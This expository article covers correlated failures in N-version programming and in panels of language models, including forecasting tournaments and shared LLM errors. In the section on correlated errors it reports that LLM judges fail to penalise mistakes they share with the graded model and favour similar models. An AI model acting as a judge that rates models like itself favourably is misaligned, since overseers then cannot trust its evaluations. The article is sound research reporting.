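Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) gives the figure of 127, and the figure below it comes from the programs' individual failure counts. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed. The excess over 127 was about 100 standard deviations, and Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence. Programs written in different places also failed together. A program from Irvine failed on all 323 inputs on which one program from Virginia failed.

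About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. This is correct in exact arithmetic, but very small angles have almost identical cosines, so after rounding a program can treat different angles as equal. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees as well as zero. That mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs.

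The same mistake did not always lead to joint failures, though. The cosine fault made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times. Knight and Leveson also found programs that failed together because of different faults, sometimes in unrelated parts of the code.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why programmers who never meet can still produce programs that fail together. Suppose a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on input x with probability q(x). Two programmers work separately, so both versions fail on that input with probability q(x)². The overall rate of joint failure is the average of q(x)² over all the inputs, and

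average of q² = (average of q)² + variance of q

The first term on the right is the rate at which the programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice separately written programs fail together more often than that.

Suppose q is 0.1 on 1 percent of inputs and zero on the rest. These are the failures per million inputs:

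| | One program | Two programs together | Majority vote of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some inputs harder than others | 1,000 | 100 | 280 |
| Independent failures | 1,000 | 1 | 3 |

If one program has failed, the input must be one of the hard ones, so the other program has a 10 percent chance of failing instead of 0.1 percent. Epidemic turning points have the same effect on forecasts, because they are hard for almost every model to predict.

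Voting makes failure more likely on an input that most programmers would get wrong, as it does with classifiers that are usually wrong. With enough versions, the vote on that input is almost certain to be wrong.

Even a small correlation between the errors of reliable programs can make them fail together far more often than independence predicts. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the average pair failed together on 13 inputs, about 35 times as many as independence predicts. The correlation between their errors was only about 0.02, compared with 0.6 among models of COVID-19 cases. Averaging a handful of forecasts with a correlation of 0.02 would help nearly as much as averaging independent ones. But these programs failed on only about one input in 1,400, so two would rarely fail together by chance, and the small correlation accounts for almost all of their joint failures.

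### The critics and the reply

The dispute that followed was partly about how much testing each program needs. Avizienis had suggested in 1984 that engineers might get higher reliability at lower cost by combining versions that had skipped the usual testing. He and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph attributed Knight and Leveson's result to a casual programming process. They objected that the task was small, the acceptance tests were too few, and the student programmers had no required method of development. In their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), they removed 82 faults before accepting the programs and found only one identical pair among them.

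Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They also pointed out that counting identical faults does not measure how often programs fail together, and that they found no test of independence in the UCLA papers. UCLA's specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. Knight and Leveson's best evidence was a NASA study of 20 programs from four universities, which used a method close to UCLA's. Kelly took part in the study, and it also found that the failures were not independent.

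Knight and Leveson never concluded that voting was useless. In their experiment, a single version failed on about 700 inputs per million and a vote of three failed on about 40. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one. In the NASA study, voting reduced failures from about 6,000 per million to 200. These are large gains, but an engineer who had assumed independence would have expected far fewer failures.

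Joseph objected that if three programs give three different wrong answers, the vote produces no answer instead of a wrong one, which he did not count as a complete failure. Knight and Leveson replied that a system has failed if it produces no answer when one is needed. Which view is right depends on whether there is a safe way to stop, as there is for a train that can wait at a red signal but not for an aircraft whose flight controls have to keep working. A weather service is closer to the aircraft, because it has to publish a forecast even when its models disagree.

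*An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk, 2005) showed that better training, a stable specification and cleaner procedures can greatly reduce joint failures, according to a later summary in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026). So the critics were probably right that the process matters. But *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) had already concluded that separate versions bring some gain, that experts disagree about how much, and that nobody can simply assume independence.

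This matters most to regulators, who have to decide whether a system is safe enough before anyone uses it. Littlewood and colleagues give two examples. Britain's nuclear inspectorate accepted software for the Sizewell B reactor's protection system on the basis that it would fail at most once in 1,000 demands, which engineers can check by testing. Flight-control software must fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at such levels. A regulator who accepted a reliability figure based on that assumption would be relying on something nobody could confirm.

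### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programmers come from the same population and find the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to teams that use different methods, such as different programming languages or algorithms. If method A fails on input x with probability q_A(x) and method B with probability q_B(x), the rate of joint failure is

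average of q_A × q_B = (average of q_A)(average of q_B) + covariance of q_A and q_B

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, and the two programs then fail together less often than independent ones would. For example, if each method fails only on its own 1 percent of inputs, 10 percent of the time, and the two sets of inputs do not overlap, the programs never fail together. An institution that wants a second model should therefore look for one that is likely to fail on different cases.

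### Programs written by language models

N-version programming used to be rare because writing several versions of a program cost several times as much as writing one. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) uses them to repeat the 1986 experiment. The researchers gave the original specification to 23 models from several companies, running in five coding systems, and asked each model for one version each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those never failed on a million inputs.

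At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, nearly four times the expected 115. The excess was tenfold in 1986, but the failures here were more concentrated. The published totals imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs.

Most of them made the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, a program needs the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead used the circle that passes through all three, which is enormous if the points are almost in a line. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs written by several companies' models.

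Voting still helped, reducing the average number of failures from 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a vote of three. One very poor program caused more than half of the single-program failures, and voting removed nearly all the errors that only it made. Voting could not help on the 419 shared inputs when two of the three programs had failed on them. About 31 percent of the possible trios included two such programs, and those trios account for almost all of the 131 failures.

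Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on a larger set of tasks, 224 programming-contest problems. They left out the largest frontier models, partly because of cost. Voting raised average reliability from 0.88 for one program to 0.91 for five. Groups that mixed models achieved 44 percent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed, while groups of five programs from one model achieved 24 percent. Changing the instructions to the model made almost no difference.

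The programs' failures overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest allowed, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory would suggest. No combination beat the best single model. The most reliable pair scored 0.97, while one of its members, GPT-OSS, scored 0.98 alone. Nogueira and colleagues therefore advise developers to test the strongest single model before paying for several versions.

Almeida and colleagues paired AI-written programs with human ones from before language models were common. They counted a pair as failing only if both programs failed. This suits a reactor shutdown system that either program can trigger, but it is an easier standard than a majority vote. The table shows how many times less often a pair failed than a single program did, for two of their three problems:

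| Problem and failure rate of one program | Two human programs | Two AI programs | One of each | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1, 1 in 10,000 | 168 | 3,345 | 6,342 | 10,000 |
| Factovisors, 1 in 100,000 | 212 | 119 | 407 | 100,000 |

The mixed pairs did best on both problems, and in some comparisons on 3n+1 they did better than they would have if their failures were independent, which Littlewood and Miller had said was possible. On each of 3,725 test inputs for that problem, about 43 percent of the human programs failed, but only about 2.5 percent of the programs from commercial AI models did. On Factovisors, however, the mixed pairs were far from independent.

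These are short, well-known problems whose solutions the models may have seen in training. The advantage of mixed pairs may also shrink as more programmers write code with AI, because new human versions could then fail on the same inputs as the AI-written ones.

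## Panels of language models in forecasting tournaments

Language models can make forecasts. For example, a model asked whether Discord will announce plans to go public before July 1, 2025 can read the news and give a probability, which someone can score after that date. Each forecast takes little compute, so it is easy to ask a dozen models the same question and combine their answers.

In an early test, *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* (2024), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues put 31 yes-or-no questions from a live tournament to 12 language models and took the median of the 12 probabilities. Its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of a crowd of 925 people, but with so few questions the test could rule out only a fairly large difference between the two crowds. According to *Wisdom of the Machines* (Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues, 2026), giving the models the human median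 in the same study improved their forecasts, but averaging the human and machine forecasts worked better. Schoenegger's study did not test other ways of combining the models, or whether any of them could beat the best single model. Douven (2026) took up both questions in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*.

### Questions whose answers the models may have read

Douven collected 254 questions from Manifold, a prediction market where people bet play money on events, and asked 15 language models for a probability on each. Five were small enough to run on a personal computer. The other ten run on their makers' servers and included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken. The models could not search the internet and could write only a few hundred words of reasoning.

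All the questions had already resolved when Douven asked them. A language model learns from text written before a certain date, its training cutoff, and it may have read about any event that happened before then. Researchers call this contamination. It gives a model the same kind of unfair advantage as testing an epidemic model on hospital figures that were corrected later. Douven therefore set apart 94 "clean" questions that resolved after September 1, 2025, later than every model's cutoff. These are the Brier scores of the averaged forecasts:

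| | First 208 questions | 94 clean questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the ten larger models | 0.254 | 0.312 |
| Mean of the five small models | 0.345 | 0.340 |
| How much worse the small models did | 35.8% | 8.9% |

The small models did about equally badly on both sets, while the larger ones lost most of their lead. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was on the right side of 50 percent for 70 percent of the questions that resolved before its cutoff, but for only 44 percent of the later ones. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth, and LLaMA 3.1 8B, one of the small models, rose from fourteenth to sixth.

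Memorised answers may explain only part of this. FutureSearch, a company that evaluates AI forecasters, points out that a later training cutoff can help a model even if its training data does not include the outcomes, because the data covers more recent news. Most of the larger models had later cutoffs, and their information becomes more outdated as the questions move further past those cutoffs. Either way, an institution that chooses a model by its record on old questions may just be choosing the one with the latest cutoff.

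### Learned weights and the 50 percent benchmark

On the first 208 questions, averaging the forecasts worked much as the squared-error identity suggests. The 15 models had an average Brier score of 0.342 and the best had 0.273, while the mean of all 15 forecasts scored 0.266. Leaving out the five small models improved the score of the mean forecast to 0.254, so the weakest models had made the pool worse.

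Douven also tried two methods that learn from past questions how to combine the forecasts. Logistic regression gives each model a weight, adds up the weighted probabilities and converts the total into a new probability. A small neural network can learn more complicated rules. Both learned from 160 older questions, and on the clean questions both beat the simple averages and all 15 single models:

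| Forecast | Brier score on the clean questions |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.241 |
| 50 percent every time | 0.250 |
| Neural network | 0.264 |
| Mean of 15 models | 0.313 |
| Median of 15 models | 0.343 |

All 15 individual models did worse than the neural network, which did worse than a forecaster who always answers 50 percent. The models were overconfident, and a forecast of 90 percent receives a penalty of 0.81 if the event does not happen. Only the logistic regression beat the 50 percent benchmark, and by less than 4 percent.

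Much of the gain from learned weights may therefore come from more cautious forecasts. The logistic regression was more accurate than the plain mean on only 46 of the 94 questions, and its better average came from a smaller number of questions on which it was much more accurate. But caution can't explain the whole gain. In random pairs of one true and one false statement, the plain mean gave the true one the higher probability about 50 percent of the time, which is no better than chance. The logistic regression did so 63 percent of the time, so its forecasts contained some information that the mean had lost.

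Nine of the 15 weights were negative, so a higher probability from any of those nine models lowered the combined forecast. Douven also found a much simpler rule, which subtracts Claude Haiku's probability from Gemini Pro's and converts the difference into a probability. If Gemini Pro gives 80 percent and Claude Haiku 50 percent, the result is 57 percent. This rule scored 0.243 on the clean questions, almost as good as the logistic regression. But the rule is cautious because it can only produce forecasts between 27 and 73 percent. Douven also derived it from a network trained on about half of the clean questions, so this score somewhat overstates the rule's accuracy.

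Douven argues that a model's learned weight depends more on how unusual its errors are than on how accurate it is. The size of the weight had a correlation of 0.48 with how much the model's errors differed from the others', and only −0.08 with its accuracy rank. This agrees with the theory of combining forecasts, but with only 15 models, the 0.48 correlation falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

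Manifold's traders were far more accurate than any of the models. GPT-5.4 had a cutoff of September 2024, when only 27 of the first 208 questions had resolved. It scored 0.347, while the market's prices at that date scored 0.204 (lower is better). However, the models in this test had to answer from memory, whereas AI forecasters in tournaments can usually search the news.

### Which five forecasts to buy

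Aitchison and colleagues at the forecasting company Mantic gave their models news to read. They studied which models to use when limited to five forecasts per question. Their 113 yes-or-no questions came from a 2025 tournament for AI forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting website, and resolved after every model's training cutoff.

Aitchison and colleagues compared Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained further on forecasting questions. Each model forecast every question three times. Five forecasts can be divided among five models in 126 ways. The researchers allowed at most three forecasts from any one model, which left 101 possible teams, and they scored all of them.

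The score is a logarithmic one, on which 50 percent earns 0 points and certainty in the right answer earns 100. To see how replaceable a model was, they removed it from the best team and found the best team that did without it:

| Model | Forecasts in the best team | Points per question lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Extra-trained gpt-oss-120b | 2 | 0.6 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | less than 0.1 |
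| GPT-5 | 1 | less than 0.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0 | 0 |

Grok 4 ranked third when each model forecast alone, but it was the hardest to replace because its probabilities differed more from those of the others. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave such similar forecasts that either could almost replace the other. Averaging those two gained at most 0.6 points over the better one, while adding the model with extra training gained about 2.7 points.

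These differences are small. Losing 1.7 points per question is like lowering the probability of the correct answer from 75.9 to 75 percent. Aitchison and colleagues chose the best team and scored it on the same questions, so some of its lead over the other 100 teams must be luck, and they gave no confidence intervals. Over 113 questions, Grok 4's contribution adds up to about 190 points. Grok 4 could have contributed that much by raising the team's probability for the correct answer from 30 to 40 percent on five questions. The ranking of the models could change with another set of questions.

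The paper also reports that the best team never takes all its forecasts from one model, but the limit of three per model made such a team impossible. The calculation replaced each model's forecasts with the average of its three attempts, so giving a model a second place on the team increased its weight without adding a new forecast. The test therefore provides little evidence about the value of asking one model repeatedly.

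### Several models or several answers from one

Talebirad and colleagues compared different models with repeated answers from one model, though the task was estimating from pictures instead of forecasting events. They asked GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2 to estimate the weights of people and small objects and the prices of Amazon products from 100 pictures of each kind. For the weights, they asked each model 75 times per picture, at five settings of the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. They also asked each model for a single answer with the randomness turned off.

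Combining repeated answers from one model was only slightly more accurate than using a single answer. Taking the median of one answer each from Qwen2-VL, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.2 helped more. For example, the first two guessed too low for a person's weight and Llama 3.2 guessed too high, so the median was closer to the truth than any single model's estimate. Asking Llama 3.2 another 75 times would mostly have produced more high guesses. Running one weather model many times has the same limitation.

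The median of the three models beat 68 percent of the individual answers on average. This test is easier than it sounds, because the median of three answers can never be the furthest from the truth. A single model did better than the median on some tasks, but no model was best on every task.

When Talebirad and colleagues added the product's title to the picture, the average error of the median price estimate fell from 88 to 45 percent, a larger improvement than pooling produced. Adding a person's height or an object's dimensions made no statistically significant difference, probably because these facts did not resolve the main uncertainty in the models' estimates.

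### Bots against professional forecasters

Metaculus runs live tournaments for bots, programs that use one or more language models to research and forecast a question. Nobody knows the answers when the bots submit their forecasts, so contamination is not a problem. Metaculus also selects ten professional forecasters, based on their records on the site, to answer some of the same questions as a team.

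Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, explains how the comparison worked in the spring. Metaculus ranked the bots on questions that the professionals did not answer, and the ten best became the bot team. Unlike the best team in Aitchison and colleagues' test, it therefore had no chance to benefit from lucky answers to the questions used for its final score. For yes-or-no questions, the bot team's forecast was the median of its members' probabilities. On each question, the team's score against the professionals was

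100 × ln(bot team's probability for what happened / professionals' probability for what happened)

A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores for six seasons. The last column converts each one into the bots' typical probability for what happened, as a share of the professionals':

| Season | Bot team's average score | Share of the professionals' probability |
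|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 89% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 91% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 84% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 99% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 99.7% |

The summer difference between the two teams was not statistically significant (p = 0.935), and the data are compatible with a tie or a modest lead for either team. In the spring, when the teams shared 99 questions, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference ran from −4.9 to 2.4.

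A second benchmark supports the same conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) compares AI models with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the objection is reasonable. It does not apply to the Metaculus tournaments, where the professionals forecast the same questions as the bots in the same season.

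### Whether the bot team beat its best bot

In the spring, the bot that had ranked first on the other questions scored −4.5 against the professionals when Metaculus entered it alone. Teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Pooling seems to have helped, and two bots were enough for most of the gain, but the difference could be due to chance.

Teams became less accurate as they grew beyond around ten bots, and accuracy levelled off at around 50. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, as bad as the ten best bots had been in 2024. The flu and COVID-19 ensembles worked well with dozens of entries, but anyone can enter a bot, and a median gives a careless bot the same weight as a good one. Many of the bots were also similar. In the spring, more than a third were Metaculus's own, which ran different language models with the same instructions.

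Individual professionals still did better than individual bots. Nine of the ten beat every bot in the spring, and four did so in the summer. The two teams were closer than the individuals, probably in part because the professionals could see and discuss each other's forecasts. Each professional's forecast already drew on the others' knowledge, so averaging the ten added less than it did for the bots, which worked separately.

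### Ten builders using one company's models

The bots on the team had different builders, but most probably relied on the same language model. After the spring tournament, Metaculus asked the builders how their bots worked. Excluding Metaculus's own bots, the ten best bots whose builders replied all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model for the final forecast, and nine of them used GPT-5.4. These ten overlapped heavily with the ten bots on the team, though the two groups were not identical.

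Two bots that use GPT-5.4 can make different forecasts because they may find different news articles or give the model different instructions. Some also combine it with other models. The best bot with public code, nostreambot, includes Grok because its forecasts have a low correlation with those of the other models. Low correlation also made Grok 4 hard to replace in Aitchison and colleagues' test. But if GPT-5.4 is wrong about, for example, how often governments miss their own deadlines, most of the bots are likely to err in the same direction.

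The survey provides little support for mixing models within a bot. Bots that combined several models did no better than the others, with a correlation of −0.10 between combining models and score. Using GPT-5.4 had the strongest correlation with a good score, at 0.42. However, the survey covered 33 features across about 40 bots, and none of the correlations was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Builders described their own bots, and prizewinners were much more likely to reply. The results are too weak to contradict Aitchison and colleagues, but they suggest that entrants gained more from a strong model than from a varied set.

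Bots that looked up similar questions or prediction markets also tended to score better (0.34). If this link is real, part of the bots' accuracy comes from human forecasters. The bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts, but a market price for a similar event combines many other people's judgement. An agency that compared such a bot with a prediction market would then be consulting the same source twice.

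Nobody is accountable for the bot team's forecast, because the team exists only in Metaculus's analysis. Hobbyists made seven of the ten best bots in the spring, and they can change or abandon them at any time. An agency using such a team would have to maintain the bots itself and take responsibility for the result. It would also depend on OpenAI, because most of the team could stop working at once if OpenAI withdrew one model.

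### Averaging the professionals and the bots

An agency that can afford both teams can average their forecasts. On Metaculus's logarithmic score, the average of two probabilities never scores below the midpoint of their separate scores. In the summer, an equal average of the two teams' forecasts would therefore have finished at most 0.13 points behind the professionals, and any substantial disagreement between the teams would have put it ahead. For example, suppose one team gives 60 percent to the outcome that occurs and the other gives 80 percent, and on the next question these figures are reversed. The average, 70 percent on both questions, would beat each team by about one point per question.

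The teams appear to disagree. In the spring, the professionals did better on 64 percent of the questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins, so the overall result was close. The professionals had three days for each question, while the bots had 90 minutes. An agency with urgent questions, or with hundreds of minor ones, may be able to use only the bots.

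## Why language models from different companies make the same mistakes

An agency that asks language models from three companies for a forecast doesn't depend on one supplier, but several large tests have found that such models tend to make the same mistakes. This can happen even when the models don't communicate. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading signals, researchers asked each model separately, and the models still agreed.

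### The same wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Most of their data came from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, Stanford University's HELM and one run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

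| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 60% | 42% |
| Same wrong answer if models picked at random | 33% | 13% |

HELM's questions have three wrong options each, so two models picking among them at random would pick the same one a third of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have nine, which makes chance agreement rarer. All the pairs of models on Hugging Face and 97.5 percent of those on HELM agreed more often than they would by chance.

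Random picking is a low standard, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If 70 percent of the models that miss a question choose one wrong option and 15 percent choose each of the other two, two unrelated models that both miss it will give the same answer about 54 percent of the time. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) used a stricter baseline that keeps each model's usual spread of wrong answers. It found signs that GPT-4.1 and Claude models share confident errors, but its 46 questions were too few for a firm result.

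Kim and colleagues also looked for features that predict which models make the same mistakes. On Hugging Face, two models from the same company chose the same wrong answer 6.6 percentage points more often than other pairs, and two with the same base architecture did so 7.6 points more often. On HELM, coming from the same company added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered more. Two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer on about 60 percent of the questions both missed, compared with about 74 percent for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate.

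Accurate models may make more similar mistakes partly because of which questions they still get wrong. Weak models make scattered mistakes, even on easy questions, while strong models mostly miss questions that have a very tempting wrong option or whose official answer is itself wrong. When the official answer is wrong, the strong models may all give the correct answer and have it scored as a shared mistake.

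Some pairs of models are so alike that they probably have a common origin. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between them. An agency that bought both would have gained almost nothing from the second.

Shared errors also make one model a poor judge of another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, any mistake they shared with the judge was counted as correct. This overrated models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

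In a third test, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. The researchers rated some of the pairs by hand, and the models' errors against those ratings had a correlation of about 0.65 with one another. Some of this correlation may come from errors in the human ratings, because if a person rates a good résumé too low, every model will seem to have rated it too high. Kim and colleagues also used the models' ratings to simulate the effects on job applicants.

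### Correcting for accuracy

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by looking only at joint errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, keep all the questions and subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Their measure is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

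The score for agreement beyond chance is 0 for unrelated models and 1 at most. If two unrelated models are each right on 90 percent of four-option questions, both are right on 81 percent and both are wrong on 1 percent. When both are wrong, they pick the same answer a third of the time, so they agree on 81.3 percent of questions by chance. Two models with the same accuracy that agree on 88 percent score 0.36. Two models that are each right half the time would agree on only 33.3 percent by chance, so agreeing on 88 percent would give them a score of 0.82.

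Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were.

The measure also depends on the models' confidence, which complicates this result. Observed agreement is the chance that two models would give the same answer if each drew its answer at random from its own stated probabilities. Two identical models would score 1 if they were always certain, but only about 0.13 if they always put 70 percent on the right option and 30 percent on one wrong option. If better models are also more confident, their similarity will seem to rise even if their top answers are no more alike than before. Goel and colleagues found consistent trends with other measures, so confidence probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

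They also had nine models mark free-text answers from 39 others. The judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model as correct, but only 67 percent of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, getting 51 percent right compared with 41 percent for the small Qwen model.

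### Hard questions or shared blind spots

Models can also fail together because some questions are hard for every model, as happened with separately written programs. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the two leaderboards to account for this in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, where monoculture means that many models give the same outputs more often than they should. They estimated each question's difficulty and each model's ability, used these to predict how likely each model was to answer correctly, and checked whether the remaining errors were still correlated. Most of the correlation disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative. Nikhil Garg co-wrote both this paper and Kim and colleagues' paper, so the two don't come from rival groups.

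But the new analysis could hide a real problem, because it estimates difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model had learned the same mistake about tax law, they would all fail the tax questions, and the calculation would label those questions as hard. Jo and colleagues showed that this can happen. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the errors looked unrelated, but correlations emerged as they added models from other companies. The Hugging Face models also fell into two clusters, which matched their developers and families better than their strengths in particular subjects. Jo and colleagues conclude that some monoculture exists among the Hugging Face models, but the HELM data can't settle the question.

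*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measures difficulty independently of the models, by how much people disagreed about each item. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence follows from another, on 1,000 items that 100 people had also labelled. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent voting would have produced less than one such case. Difficulty explained only 7 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters, or 13.5 percent with a finer scale.

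People's errors on the same items were much less alike than the models'. Across three datasets, Kohli found 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes among human judges and 2.2 to 2.5 among the models. However, this comparison favours people because Kohli counted the majority human answer as correct, so the human majority could never be marked wrong. Models that all read a sentence differently from most people were all marked wrong.

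What an agency can do about shared errors depends on their cause. If nobody can answer a question, a different forecaster won't help, but if the models share a blind spot, a person or a simple statistical method might catch the error.

### Three models forecasting the same events

The tests so far used questions that already had answers. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The models saw each question's title and background but could not search for news. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose slightly, to 0.78, without the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

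By the earlier formula, three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro concludes that the models are effectively "a single oracle with noise". But 0.77 overstates how similar their judgments were, because all three models were scored against the same outcomes.

Suppose an event has a true chance of 70 percent and two forecasters both say so. If it doesn't happen, both are 0.7 too high, although neither has misjudged anything. Call the average variance of this chance element v. If each forecaster also makes independent errors of judgment with variance s², each one's total error has variance v + s², and the two share the part v. The correlation between their errors is then

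v / (v + s²)

This is well above zero even though their judgments are unrelated. The same problem arose with the professional economists, whose errors all included growth that nobody could have foreseen.

Spiro's figures allow a rough check that the paper doesn't include. The Metaculus crowd's Brier score on these questions, 0.084, can stand in for v, and the three models' average, 0.175, can stand in for v + s². Dividing the first by the second gives about 0.48, the correlation that forecasters would have shown even if their judgment errors were completely independent. Adjusting for the models' tendency to overestimate the chance of "yes" raises this to about 0.52, and using only the questions that the models had probably not seen lowers it to 0.43.

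The remaining correlation implies that the models' errors of judgment, excluding chance, were correlated at about 0.56. On these assumptions, averaging the three models' forecasts would lower their Brier score from 0.175 to about 0.15, compared with about 0.11 if these errors had been independent.

Even 0.56 partly reflects outdated information as well as shared misjudgment, because Metaculus forecasters could follow the news while the models had only what they had learned in training. Two models might both sensibly give a bill a 60 percent chance of passing when the crowd already knows it has failed. Letting the models search could remove that part of the error. The crowd makes mistakes too, so 0.084 is probably somewhat higher than the unavoidable error, which would bias 0.56 in the other direction.

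Spiro contrasts the 0.77 correlation with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, citing a 2014 paper by Mannes, Soll and Larrick, but doesn't explain how that paper measured it. The two figures are probably not comparable, because the human range seems to come from other kinds of questions or another measure of error. With v at 0.084, people with independent judgments would need a Brier score of 0.28 to have a correlation as low as 0.3, which is worse than answering 50 percent every time. *TimeSeek* (2026) found correlations of only 0.19 to 0.41 between the errors of AI forecasters and those of prediction markets, but it ignored the direction of the errors, so its figures aren't comparable with 0.77 either.

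Spiro also tested whether people had started to copy the models' errors. On 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, the crowd's forecasts later moved towards those of the models. After Spiro accounted for movement towards the true outcome, the crowd had moved an estimated 2 percent or so of the way towards the models' forecasts, which was not statistically significant. The study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect that small. It also used forecasts that the models made in 2025, which may differ from what Metaculus users would have read in early 2023. It is therefore still unclear whether people copy the models' errors.

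### What makes the models alike

Spiro suggests that the models make the same mistakes because they learned from much of the same public internet. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked models from four families about 300 writing systems and found that their answers differed from the expected ones in almost the same directions. The study attributes this to shared web text, although similar tuning could also explain it.

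Spiro's own evidence is that people and AI models made similar errors on questions from before ChatGPT existed. Across five subject categories, the sizes of the crowd's biases and the models' biases had a correlation of 0.87, as if the models had learned human biases from human writing. But the people and the models answered the same questions, so chance outcomes would have shifted both sets of figures in the same direction. The technology category had only 16 questions from that period, so a few unexpected outcomes could have produced much of its apparent bias.

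There is experimental evidence that tuning, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, makes errors more correlated. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of the same model before and after Direct Preference Optimization, a tuning step that trains a model to favour the preferred answer in each of many pairs. In the Tulu 3 models from the research institute AllenAI, this step raised the error correlation between repeated answers to the same questions from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one.

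This shows that tuning makes one model's answers more uniform, but not that it makes different companies' models more alike, since a model could become perfectly consistent and still differ from its competitors. Goel and colleagues have more direct but weaker evidence on this question. They found that the link between accuracy and similar mistakes was stronger among models tuned to follow instructions.

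Begin and colleagues compared tuned models from four developers and found an error correlation of 0.40 between different models and 0.68 between repeated answers from the same model. All the questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. Models trained on similar web text are especially likely to make the same mistakes on such questions, so the 0.40 may be higher than it would be on other questions.

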